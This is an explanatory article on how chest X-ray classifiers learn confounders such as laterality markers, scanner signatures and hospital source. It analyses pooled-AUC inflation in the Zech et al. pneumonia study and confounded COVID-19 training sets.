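# Hospital markers, scanner signatures and other confounders learned by medical imaging models

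## Chest X-rays, classifiers and confounders

Medical imaging models, today almost always neural networks, use an X-ray or other scan to estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease. Some rely on features of the image that don't show the disease, such as a letter in the corner, the noise of one make of scanner, or a tube that doctors inserted after the diagnosis. Researchers have documented the problem most fully in chest X-rays.

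The physician John Zech described an early case in a blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* Zech gave an X-ray with a suspicious patch in the upper right lung to a network trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network estimated the risk of pneumonia at 2.4%, which was twice the dataset average and ranked at the 88th percentile. The patch had lowered the estimate, while the word PORTABLE in one upper corner, the markers for the patient's side in the other, and the lower edges of the image had raised it. Zech traced this with a saliency map, which shows which parts of an image most influenced a model's output. This one divides the X-ray into a 7 × 7 grid of squares and plots ln(p_square / p_average) for each, where p_square is the probability of disease computed from that square and p_average is the rate in the dataset.

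### What an X-ray file holds besides anatomy

Hospitals store X-rays in a format called DICOM, which combines the image with metadata about the patient and the examination. Some of the same information also appears in the image as "burned-in" text. The compilers of a Boston hospital's collection of 377,110 chest X-rays had to remove patient details from both the metadata and the pixels before releasing it publicly, according to *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs*. A classifier usually receives only the pixels, so deleting metadata does not stop it from using information that remains in the image.

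The laterality marker, a metal or digital R or L that shows the patient's right or left side, has to stay in the image. Anatomy is an unreliable guide because some people's organs are mirrored, and a mistake can kill. *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning* describes a premature baby with a collapsed lung who died after doctors working from an unmarked X-ray opened the wrong side of the chest. The American College of Radiology's *ACR–SPR–STR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Portable (Mobile Unit) Chest Radiography* says staff should check the marking on every image, but practice is much less uniform. *Effectiveness of Deep Learning Algorithms to Determine Laterality in Radiographs* reports that at one practice that takes about 500,000 radiographs a year, up to half lacked a properly encoded side in the metadata. For such images, the mark in the picture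 may be the only record of the side. Its form varies between institutions. At the NIH, for instance, technologists lay a metal token on the patient.

The direction of the X-ray beam affects how the chest looks in the image. In the routine examination, the patient stands upright and the beam passes from back to front in a posteroanterior (PA) projection, which the American College of Radiology pairs with a side view. Patients who cannot stand usually get the reverse, an anteroposterior (AP) projection, often while lying down. The heart lies towards the front of the chest, so in an AP image it is farther from the detector and casts a larger shadow. A shorter distance between the X-ray source and the detector enlarges the shadow further, and staff in intensive care often work at 40 inches where 72 would be ideal, according to *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)*. Lying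 flat also shifts blood towards the top of the lungs and makes fluid around the lung harder to tell from disease inside it. Both projections are common in research data. In *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, Yayan (2026) counted 67,299 PA and 44,805 AP images in the NIH's public collection.

Most patients who cannot stand also cannot be taken to the radiology department, so a technologist wheels a portable X-ray machine to the bedside. The American College of Radiology's reasons for using a portable machine include critical illness, life-support devices, a condition that rules out transport, and the need to check for a collapsed lung straight after a procedure. A portable image is therefore evidence that the patient is seriously ill, even before anyone looks at the lungs. The inference is imperfect, because newborns also get portable X-rays.

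Manufacturers also leave traces in images, because each one's software sharpens edges and suppresses noise differently. Images from different machines can also be stored differently. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues found that Mount Sinai Hospital in New York used Konica Minolta machines on its wards and Fujifilm machines in its emergency department. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with distinctive text and an inverted greyscale, so that air appeared white.

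Dataset compilers then process the images again by shrinking them, adjusting the contrast and often compressing them to JPG. The processing differs between public collections. Researchers commonly shrink the images once more, to 224 × 224 pixels, because standard networks take inputs of that size. This processing may erase small nodules and fine lung markings. Zech and colleagues argued that this loss can lead a model to rely on confounding information.

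### Labels mined from reports

Researchers need a label for every image to train a classifier. The large public collections have too many images for doctors to label by hand, so their compilers took the labels from radiologists' written reports. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reviews how this works in the four most used collections. For MIMIC-CXR and Stanford's CheXpert, a program applies hand-written rules to each report and marks 14 common findings. The NIH compilers used a similar text-mining program. For PadChest, which comes from a hospital in Spain, the compilers trained a neural network on Spanish reports, and people reviewed 27% of the reports by hand.

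Programs that label images from radiology reports have trouble with negation and doubt. Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a report that was labelled as pneumonia even though it concludes "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". The label also applies to the whole report, so an image can be labelled with a finding that appears only in another view from the same study. Zech and colleagues used a looser standard for Mount Sinai studies than the NIH's, counting a study as positive whenever the radiologist raised the disease as a possibility. The prevalence of a disease in a dataset, meaning the share of images labelled with it, therefore depends on how radiologists write and how software labels their reports, as well as on how many patients are ill.

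### How a network turns pixels into a probability

For each training image the network outputs a number p between 0 and 1. The label y is 1 if the report mentions the disease and 0 if it does not. The training program computes a loss,

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

which is near zero when p is close to y and grows without limit as p approaches the wrong end. It then adjusts the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches of images. The network that Zech and colleagues trained had 6,963,081 weights. Only p and y enter the formula, so the loss is the same whether p came from the lung or from the corner of the image.

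Developers usually take a network already trained on everyday photographs, often from the ImageNet collection, and continue its training on X-rays. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) points out that many current models predict several findings at once or generate the text of a report. The training signal for these models still comes from radiologists' reports.

Two families of architecture, or network design, dominate. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, typically 3 × 3, across the image. At each position it multiplies the values under the grid by the weights and adds up the results, which produces a map of where some simple pattern, such as an edge, occurs. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's maps. The maps shrink, and one value in a late layer depends on a large area of the original image. In the versions common for chest X-rays, a 224 ×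 224 image ends as a 7 × 7 grid, which produces the squares in Zech's saliency map. The network averages over that grid, giving a square in the corner the same weight as a square over the lung, and a last layer converts the averages into p.

ResNet and DenseNet are convolutional networks that differ in how their layers are connected. A ResNet block computes F(x) from its input x and outputs x + F(x), which makes very deep networks easier to train. In DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. The numbers in ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are their layer counts.

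A vision transformer first cuts the image into patches. A 224 × 224 image yields 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The network converts each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a code for its position. In an operation called attention, it then computes a query vector q_i, a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i from every patch i. It updates patch i with a weighted average of all the value vectors, where patch j's weight is proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d) and d is the length of the vectors. After a dozen or more such layers, a final layer converts the result into p. Information from a distant corner of the image can reach the centre in the first layer of a transformer, whereas it needs many layers to do so in a convolutional network.

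### What the tests measure

The usual score for a classifier is the AUC (also AUROC), the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that the model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC depends only on ranking, a model can have a high AUC even when all its probabilities are far too high. Rafferty and Rajan also object that the AUC does not show how many patients a model would miss at the threshold a hospital chose.

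An internal test uses unseen images from the hospitals that supplied the training data, while an external test uses images from other hospitals. Careful researchers put all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set, since otherwise the model could do well by recognising the patient.

A model can pass an internal test without using any information from the lungs. Suppose two hospitals contribute 1,000 images each, and 300 images from the first and 100 from the second are labeled pneumonia. A rule that ranks every image from the first hospital above every image from the second, and treats images from the same hospital as ties, has an AUC of 0.66 on the combined set. The rule scores 0.5 within either hospital alone and is useless at a third hospital, where neither hospital's marker appears.

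### Confounders, cues and shortcuts

In this example the hospital is a confounder, meaning something other than the disease that is correlated with both the image and the diagnosis in a dataset. The hospital determines the marker, and its patients and reporting habits affect the label. The marker is a cue, meaning any image feature that a model can use to predict the label, whether or not it shows disease. A white patch in the lung is also a cue. The ranking rule is a shortcut, meaning a decision rule that uses a cue other than signs of the disease and works only while that cue is correlated with the label.

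Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" to mean the cue itself. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, advises against this. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that arise when a dataset is assembled. For example, portable X-ray machines are used for sicker patients nearly everywhere, but the link between one style of marker and pneumonia may exist only because the dataset pools images from two particular hospitals.

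Shortcuts are easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a network fits peculiarities of its training images and then does badly on new images from the same source. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the two by which test they fail. Overfitting already shows up in the internal test, while a shortcut passes that test and fails when the data differ systematically. Zech and colleagues used the standard guard against overfitting, which is to stop training once results on a held-out set no longer improve. This does not protect against shortcuts, because the held-out images carry the same markers as the training images.

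An external score alone cannot show whether a model relies on a shortcut. A model that relies entirely on the texture of the lung may still lose accuracy when a new machine renders that texture with different contrast or noise. External scores also vary with the severity of the cases and the quality of the labels, and Zech and colleagues note that they can be higher than internal ones. A model that relies on a shortcut can also score well externally. Portable machines are associated with disease in most hospitals, so a rule based on that association can remain accurate at a new hospital, but it would still miss early pneumonia in a patient who walks into a clinic.

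Age is a harder case because it is also legitimate evidence. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) found that networks can estimate a patient's age and sex from a chest X-ray and tend to exploit their correlation with the diagnosis. Doctors rightly use age too, since heart failure is more common in older people. Such knowledge of how likely a disease is before the test is called a clinical prior. Age becomes a shortcut when it predicts the diagnosis much better in the dataset than among the patients the model will be used on, as when nearly all the diseased patients in the dataset are old and the healthy ones young. Relying on age can be a problem even if the correlation is accurate. The doctor who ordered the X-ray already knows the patient's age and wants to learn what is in the lungs. If the model's probability of disease only reflects age, it adds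 little, and the doctor may count age twice.

### Localised cues, diffuse cues and cues produced by care

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, distinguish localised cues, such as a laterality marker or the word PORTABLE, from diffuse cues, which extend over the whole image. The main example of a diffuse cue is a scanner signature, a pattern of noise, contrast or processing that reveals which machine made the image. A person can find a marker and cover it, but a diffuse cue may be invisible. In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) experimented with artificial cues and chose levels of added noise and smoothing that the eye could not detect.

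Other cues exist because someone has already suspected or treated the disease. Chest drains, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, are the best-known example. Breathing tubes point to severe illness and pacemakers to chronic heart disease. Boland and colleagues mention models that used heart monitor cables to detect atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. These cues can be localised, like a drain, or diffuse, like the changes that come with an AP projection. They are more common in patients whose illness the staff already know about than in those who still need a diagnosis.

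Real images often combine several cues. In PadChest, X-rays from one manufacturer's machines have an R in the corner and any noise the machine produces. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) saw signs of a shortcut in a model tested on these images, but could not determine whether it was based on the letter or the noise.

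## Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

The study by Zech and colleagues grew out of a report that a neural network could detect pneumonia better than radiologists. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a DenseNet-121 on most of the NIH's public collection and had four Stanford radiologists read 420 of the remaining images. They scored the network and each radiologist against the other four readers using F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged images that are positive) and recall (the share of positive images that are flagged). CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, though the best scored 0.442. Neither the network nor the radiologists had side views or patient histories. A second version of CheXNet, which predicted all 14 of the NIH's findings, had an AUC of 0.768 for pneumonia.

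All of these images came from one institution, so this was an internal test. Eric Oermann of Mount Sinai, the senior author of the study by Zech and colleagues, suspected that such results were too optimistic. In an interview for Ridley's *How well does imaging AI perform in the real world?*, he explained that most noise in medical datasets is not random, because it comes from things like how a hospital positions its patients and sets up its machines.

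### Three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues rebuilt CheXNet and tested it on 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. The patients' average age was 47 at the NIH, 63 at Mount Sinai and 50 in Indiana. About 80% of the Mount Sinai images with a recorded machine type came from portable machines, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients. Pneumonia prevalence was 1.2% at the NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana.

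The labels were also produced in different ways. Curators in Indiana read the reports and labelled the images by hand, while the NIH used its text-mining program. Researchers at Mount Sinai labelled 405 reports by hand, trained a simple program on the words and word pairs in them, and used it to label the rest.

They assigned 70% of the NIH and Mount Sinai patients to training, 10% to tuning and 20% to testing. They then trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. Each network learned to predict pneumonia and eight other findings, which the researchers included only to help training. They used Indiana images only to test these networks. The networks' AUCs for pneumonia were as follows.

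| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Combining the two collections barely changed how well the network separated sick from healthy patients in the same hospital. On Mount Sinai patients, the pooled model scored 0.805, against 0.802 for the model trained only there. On NIH patients, it scored 0.733, slightly below the NIH model's 0.750. The pooled model's internal score of 0.931, by far the highest, is therefore not evidence that pooling produced a much better pneumonia detector.

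### Ranking patients by hospital alone

The gap between 0.931 and the within-hospital scores comes from the way the AUC is calculated. It compares every diseased patient with every healthy one, and in a pooled test some pairs come from the same hospital but many come from different ones. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) separates the two kinds of pair for this reason. A model can do well on the cross-hospital pairs just by giving higher scores to patients from the hospital with more disease.

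Consider a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. Let a be the share of positive images that come from Mount Sinai, and b the share of negative images that come from the NIH. The rule is right when it compares a Mount Sinai positive with an NIH negative, which happens in a fraction ab of all pairs. It is wrong when the positive is from the NIH and the negative from Mount Sinai. Pairs from the same hospital are ties and count as half. So

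AUC = ab + ½[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] = (a + b)/2.

The test set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from the NIH. At prevalences of 34.2% and 1.2%, about 2,869 positives came from Mount Sinai and 265 from the NIH, so Mount Sinai's share of the positives (a) is 91.5%. About 5,519 negatives came from Mount Sinai and 21,797 from the NIH, so the NIH's share of the negatives (b) is 79.8%. The mean of a and b is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues reported 0.861 for this comparison, which they added after outside review of their first analysis. Their figure is slightly higher because pneumonia was slightly more common in the Mount Sinai test set than in the hospital's full collection.

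A rule that knows nothing about lungs therefore scores higher on the pooled test than either single-hospital model scores at home. The same arithmetic also comes very close to the pooled model's result. Suppose a model puts all Mount Sinai patients above all NIH patients, and within each hospital ranks them exactly as well as the pooled model did. Mount Sinai positives paired with NIH negatives make up 73.0% of all pairs, and the model gets all of them right. Pairs within Mount Sinai make up 18.5% and pairs within the NIH 6.8%. The model gets the remaining 1.7% wrong. Its AUC would be

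0.730 + 0.185 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 ≈ 0.93,

and the pooled model scored 0.931.

The published scores imply that the pooled model ranked about 98% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly, compared with about 89% for the Mount Sinai model and about 79% for the NIH model. The Mount Sinai model was not trained on any NIH images, so it could not have learned that pneumonia was rarer there. Mount Sinai's patients may have looked sicker, or something about its portable images may have raised the model's estimates. Training on both hospitals raised the figure to about 98% but left the ranking within each hospital almost unchanged, so nearly all of the gain from pooling came from telling the hospitals apart.

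*Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization* (2019) describes the centre-adjusted AUC, a standard remedy among statisticians who run studies at several clinics. It averages the AUCs within each centre, weighting each by that centre's share of the positive cases. For the pooled model this gives 0.915 × 0.805 + 0.085 × 0.733, or 0.80. Weighting the AUCs of the two single-hospital models the same way, with each model tested at its own hospital, also gives 0.80.

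Pooling can also lower an AUC. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) simulates two datasets and adds a constant to a model's scores on one of them. The combined AUC is too high when the dataset with the raised scores has more cancer, and too low when it has less. A pooled AUC is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report the scores for each hospital.

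Besides inflating the score, pooling the test data makes false alarms look rarer than they would be at any one hospital. Zech and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it caught 95% of the pneumonia cases in a given test set, as a screening program might. On the pooled test, the pooled model then cleared 70.6% of the patients without pneumonia. With a threshold set the same way within each hospital, the same model cleared only 45.1% at Mount Sinai, 23.4% at the NIH and 23.0% at Indiana. The pooled threshold can be much stricter because so few of the pneumonia cases come from the NIH. A model could miss about 60% of the NIH's cases and still catch 95% of the cases overall.

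### How a network identifies the hospital

To check whether images contain information about where they came from, Zech and colleagues trained a source classifier, a network that predicts the hospital instead of the disease. It correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%), which had far fewer training images. In 2025, Rafferty and Rajan also obtained near-perfect results with a source classifier for four public datasets.

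The researchers then looked at which parts of the image the network could use to identify the hospital. For 100 NIH X-rays, they calculated how confidently the network could identify the NIH as the source from each square of its final 7 × 7 grid alone. On average, 35.7 of the 49 squares were each enough for at least 95% certainty. The lowest count for any image was 21, and in some images it was all 49. The corners contributed most, and in individual images the strongest signal often came from the laterality marker.

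Zech and colleagues concluded that the network did not need the marker, since most of the image contained some trace of its origin. They suggested that these traces came from differences in how hospitals take, process and compress images, which is plausible. But the count of squares probably overstates how widely the traces are spread. Each square draws on a large area of the original image, so one over the lung may also include information from the corner. A more direct test would be to cover the markers, retrain the classifier and measure how much accuracy it lost.

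Models can also learn to recognise departments within a single hospital. Of Mount Sinai's portable X-rays with a recorded department, 28,841 came from inpatient wards and 2,235 from the emergency department. A network trained to tell the two apart correctly classified all 5,805 ward images and 449 emergency images in the test set. The researchers noticed only later, when they inspected the images by eye, that the X-rays came from two makes of machine and that the emergency images had inverted greyscale.

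Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8%, so a model could use the department as a cue, though a weak one in this case. Ranking these patients by department alone gives an AUC of only about 0.51 by the formula above, because the rates are fairly close and nearly all the patients are in one group. The shortcut would be much more useful in a hospital that used one machine for intensive care and another for outpatients, an example from Zech and colleagues. Training and testing at a single hospital therefore does not rule out confounding.

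Saliency maps suggest that networks pick up such cues within a single institution. In *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, Zech shows maps for two NIH patients with enlarged hearts. The network used the heart in both cases. In one image, the word PORTABLE and the marker beside the patient also raised its estimate. In the other, the area around a marker that seemed to come from a fixed machine lowered it. Zech thought that networks relied on such features more for pneumonia than for enlarged hearts, probably because the signs of pneumonia are harder to see.

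### Changing the prevalence on purpose

A source classifier shows that an image contains information about the hospital, but it cannot show that a pneumonia model uses that information, because it is a separate network with a different task. To test whether a pneumonia model does, Zech and colleagues controlled how strongly the hospital predicted the disease.

The researchers assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, each with 10,000 from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In every group, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and the rate was the same for men and women. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied. In the balanced group, both hospitals had a rate of 5%. In the two "mild" groups, one hospital had nine times the rate of the other, and in the two "severe" groups, one had 99 times the rate of the other. The researchers trained a network on each group and tested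 it on held-out patients with the same split, then on the Indiana data.

The table gives the results. The 95% confidence intervals for Indiana come from the preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The third column uses the formula above to calculate each group's AUC for a rule that predicts from the hospital alone.

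| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | Hospital-only AUC | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) |

When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the model did about as well at Indiana as it did internally. As the rates diverged, the internal AUC rose and the Indiana AUC fell, whichever hospital had more pneumonia.

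The five-group experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison of natural datasets. Mount Sinai and the NIH differ in their patients' age and severity of illness, and in their machines and labels, so a difference between models trained on their full collections could have many causes. In the five groups, the researchers kept the hospitals, labelling rules, number of patients and network the same. They varied the link between hospital and diagnosis, and the internal score changed with it.

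The networks must have learned to raise their estimates for whichever hospital had more pneumonia in training, because internal AUC rose whether the cases were concentrated at Mount Sinai or at the NIH. The internal test sets had the same engineered split as the training sets, so a tendency to give Mount Sinai images somewhat higher scores, regardless of training data, could have raised AUC when the cases were concentrated there. However, the same tendency would have lowered AUC when they were concentrated at the NIH. It might still explain why the rise was larger when the cases were concentrated at Mount Sinai.

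The results at Indiana are less certain. Their confidence intervals overlap heavily, and the significance tests Zech and colleagues report compare each model's internal score with its Indiana score, not the Indiana scores with each other. The positive examples in the unbalanced groups were also less varied. When 99% of the pneumonia cases come from Mount Sinai, the network learns what pneumonia looks like almost entirely from that hospital's patients and labels. This, rather than the shortcut, could explain some of the decline at Indiana.

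Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect for a different disease in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller convolutional network, to detect enlarged hearts in images from the NIH and the Spanish PadChest collection. When both sources supplied equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, the network scored an AUC of 0.93. When 90% of the sick patients in training came from PadChest but 90% of those in the test came from the NIH, the AUC fell to 0.70. Unfamiliar machines cannot explain the fall, because both sources appeared in training and in the test. A rule based only on the source would have scored 0.10 on the reversed test, so the network was still getting a good deal of information from the heart.

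### What the Indiana test can and cannot show

The study's most quoted comparison is the pooled model's statistically significant fall from 0.931 internally to 0.815 at Indiana (P = 0.001). The internal score includes cross-hospital pairs that the model could rank by recognising the hospital, whereas a test at Indiana alone has no such pairs. The pooled model's centre-adjusted score was 0.80, slightly below its score at Indiana, so the comparison does not show a loss of skill at a new hospital.

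Although the pooled model had learned to recognise the hospital, it did better at Indiana than the other two models, which scored 0.756 and 0.725, perhaps because it had trained on more images and more varied ones. Learning to tell Mount Sinai from the NIH need not hurt a model's performance much at a third hospital. If the network treats all Indiana images as about equally similar to those from the two training hospitals, the shortcut shifts all its estimates by a similar amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. The shortcut distorts the ranking when some Indiana images look more like Mount Sinai's than others do for reasons unrelated to pneumonia.

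The Indiana figures are all imprecise, however, because only 39 of the 3,807 images there were positive. Each pneumonia case accounts for about 2.6% of the AUC. The intervals for the pooled model (0.745 to 0.885) and the Mount Sinai model (0.674 to 0.838) overlap, so the order of the three models could be due to chance.

In the headline result from Zech and colleagues, three of five comparisons between a model's internal score and its score at an outside hospital showed a significant fall. These were the pooled model at Indiana, the NIH model at Mount Sinai (0.750 to 0.695) and the Mount Sinai model at the NIH (0.802 to 0.717). The two single-hospital models also scored lower at Indiana, by 0.025 and 0.046, but these drops were not significant. Indiana had only 39 positives, so the test could easily have missed real declines of that size. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that they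 did not fix an analysis plan in advance.

### Different meanings of pneumonia

Part of the gap between Mount Sinai's very high prevalence of 34.2% and the rates at the other hospitals comes from Mount Sinai's looser labels, which counted possible pneumonia as positive. In a test on 122 reports described in the preprint, the labelling program also missed 7 of 41 positives and wrongly flagged 7 of 81 negatives. But people had identified those 41 positives by hand, and they make up 34% of the sample. This suggests that the high rate came from the patients and the loose definition rather than the program's errors.

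Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* that labels are the main reason chest X-ray models transfer badly. They trained DenseNets on four large public collections and tested each one on the others. Models for enlarged hearts, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs transferred well. For pneumonia, the NIH model did badly elsewhere, and the other models did badly on the NIH's images but well on other datasets. If differences in the images were to blame, they would not expect more than half of the findings to transfer well while the rest varied so much. They also compared the NIH's labels with those that other groups later gave the same images, and for pneumonia the F1 score for agreement on positives was as low as 10%.

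This is a serious alternative explanation for two of the three significant falls. A model that has learned Mount Sinai's broad meaning of pneumonia will lose accuracy on the NIH's labels even if it uses only the lungs in the image. The good transfer of other findings is weaker evidence against a shortcut, because a shortcut can affect some findings more than others. It helps a model more when the disease is hard to see, and pneumonia is harder to see than an enlarged heart.

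Labelling explains much less of the engineered experiment's results. Each hospital kept the same labelling rule in all five groups, yet the internal AUC still rose as the gap in prevalence widened. However, the loose Mount Sinai labels may help explain why the Indiana scores were lowest when nearly all the positive examples came from Mount Sinai.

The two explanations are also connected. Looser labels at one hospital raise its apparent prevalence, which makes the hospital a better predictor of the label. Recognising Mount Sinai would help a network predict the label just as much if the hospital's patients were no sicker than the NIH's and its radiologists only wrote "possible pneumonia" more often.

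### Rankings that transfer and thresholds that do not

Later studies have found that AUC does not always fall sharply at a new hospital. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) tested a system developed in Thailand on 5,992 cases from 13 other Thai hospitals. Its mean AUC was 0.970, compared with 0.994 where it was developed. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a DenseNet-121 on the NIH collection, as CheXNet's developers had, and tested it on images with labels agreed by several radiologists. The average AUC across eight shared findings fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford. The average across ten findings rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, which Chapagai and colleagues attributed to cleaner labels.

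The AUC measures only ranking, though, and a hospital also has to choose a threshold. Chapagai and colleagues set their thresholds on NIH data and kept them at the new sites. At Stanford, the model's sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) dropped from 42.4% to 0.8%, or one of the 121 cases, even though its AUC was still above 0.82. In the Thai study, the system detected only 66.9% of the atelectasis cases at the outside hospitals, despite an AUC of 0.983.

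Zech and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a new threshold for every test set, which a hospital could do only if it had labelled images of its own. Their calibration plots, which compare predicted risk with the observed rate of disease, show how far off the original probabilities were. A slope of 1 means the two rise at the same rate. The slope was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai model at the NIH and 10.4 for the NIH model at Mount Sinai. Such errors can occur without a shortcut, since a model trained where a third of the images are positive will make predictions that reflect that rate elsewhere. A model that has learned a separate base rate for each hospital it recognises has no correct rate to apply at a hospital that was not in its training data.

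## COVID-19 models whose positive and negative images came from different sources

Many training sets for COVID-19 detectors were more unbalanced than the most extreme groups Zech and colleagues engineered, in which one hospital had 99 times the pneumonia rate of the other. In early 2020, few researchers could get X-rays of patients with and without the new disease from the same hospitals, so many took positive images from collections made during the pandemic and negative images from older ones. Their networks often exceeded 90% accuracy, while CheXNet's AUC for pneumonia had been 0.768. In *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions*, Harkness, Hall and colleagues (2021) found such results suspicious because COVID-19 looks much like other lung infections on an X-ray.

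### How developers assembled the training sets

The first public collection of COVID-19 X-rays appeared in mid-February 2020. By September it held 679 frontal images of 412 people from 26 countries, and 468 showed patients with COVID-19 (Cohen, Morrison and colleagues, 2020, *COVID-19 Image Data Collection*). The compilers took images from the PDFs of journal articles and from websites where doctors post interesting cases. They could not control how a journal or website had processed an image, and they warned that the collection was "very biased and unbalanced". By their counts, 59% of the COVID-19 images were AP projections, compared with 36% of the others. Doctors are also more likely to publish severe or unusual cases, as Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) point out in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, a review of COVID-19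 imaging models.

Many developers took their negative images from a public collection of X-rays from children aged one to five. Roberts and colleagues found it in 16 of the 61 papers they reviewed in detail, often with no mention of the patients' ages. A network trained on adults with COVID-19 and small children without it can succeed by telling adults from children. One group trained a ResNet-50 on 50 COVID-19 images from Cohen's collection and 50 images of healthy patients from the children's collection, and reported 98% accuracy. Maguolo and Nanni (2020) describe this and similar studies in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*.

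*COVID-Net* (Wang, Lin and Wong, 2020) introduced COVIDx, the most widely used combined dataset, along with a network also called COVID-Net. COVIDx merged five public collections into 13,975 images, of which only 358 showed COVID-19. All the normal images and most of the images of other pneumonia came from a challenge that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) had run before the pandemic, using X-rays from the NIH.

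Harkness and colleagues examined a later version of COVIDx and found several cues to an image's source. The RSNA images measured 1024 × 1024 pixels and those from another collection measured 299 × 299, so resizing them to a common size could leave different artefacts. COVID-19 images from one collection consistently contained disc-shaped markers. The labels were also poor. Of the 4,305 RSNA images that COVIDx labelled as pneumonia, the NIH had labelled only 264 as pneumonia. The rest showed other abnormalities, such as fluid around the lungs.

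Some COVID-19 datasets merge collections that were themselves merged from others. Roberts and colleagues call these "Frankenstein" datasets. One such dataset combined several collections, and its compilers did not notice that one already contained another. Copies of the same image can then end up in both the training and test sets. One of the reviewed papers reported an external test on a dataset that included both collections used to train its model.

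### Complete confounding

In complete confounding, every positive image comes from one source or group of sources, and every negative image comes from another. A two-class version of COVIDx from 2021 is an example. *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen, 2022) used a test set from it with the following make-up.

| Source | COVID-19 | No COVID-19 |
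|---|---|---|
| RSNA challenge | 0 | 300 |
| Five other collections | 300 | 0 |

A perfect detector of COVID-19 would classify all 600 images correctly, but so would a rule that calls every RSNA image negative and every other image positive. The two would give different answers only for RSNA images with COVID-19 and images from the other collections without it, and the dataset has neither. The training images also lacked both kinds, so the loss could not distinguish detecting the disease from recognising the source. Adding images from the same sources or giving some images more weight in training cannot solve the problem, because neither supplies the missing kinds of image.

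Complete confounding also rules out the centre-adjusted AUC, because no source has both sick and healthy patients to compare.

The three-class version that Harkness and colleagues examined was only slightly better. The RSNA supplied all 4,638 normal images, 4,305 of the 4,347 images of other pneumonia and none of the 3,027 COVID-19 images. A rule that labelled every image from outside the RSNA as COVID-19 would have an AUC of 0.998 for separating COVID-19 from the other two classes.

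Positive and negative images can be completely confounded by date even when they come from one hospital department. *Convolutional Neural Network-Based Automatic Analysis of Chest Radiographs* describes an emergency department tool developed with 542 X-rays from the University of Turin's radiology department. The 234 positive images dated from the outbreak and the 308 controls from before the pandemic. If the department changed its machines, settings or working practices in between, a network could use traces of that change to distinguish the two groups. Using only PA images removed one likely cue.

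### The published detectors

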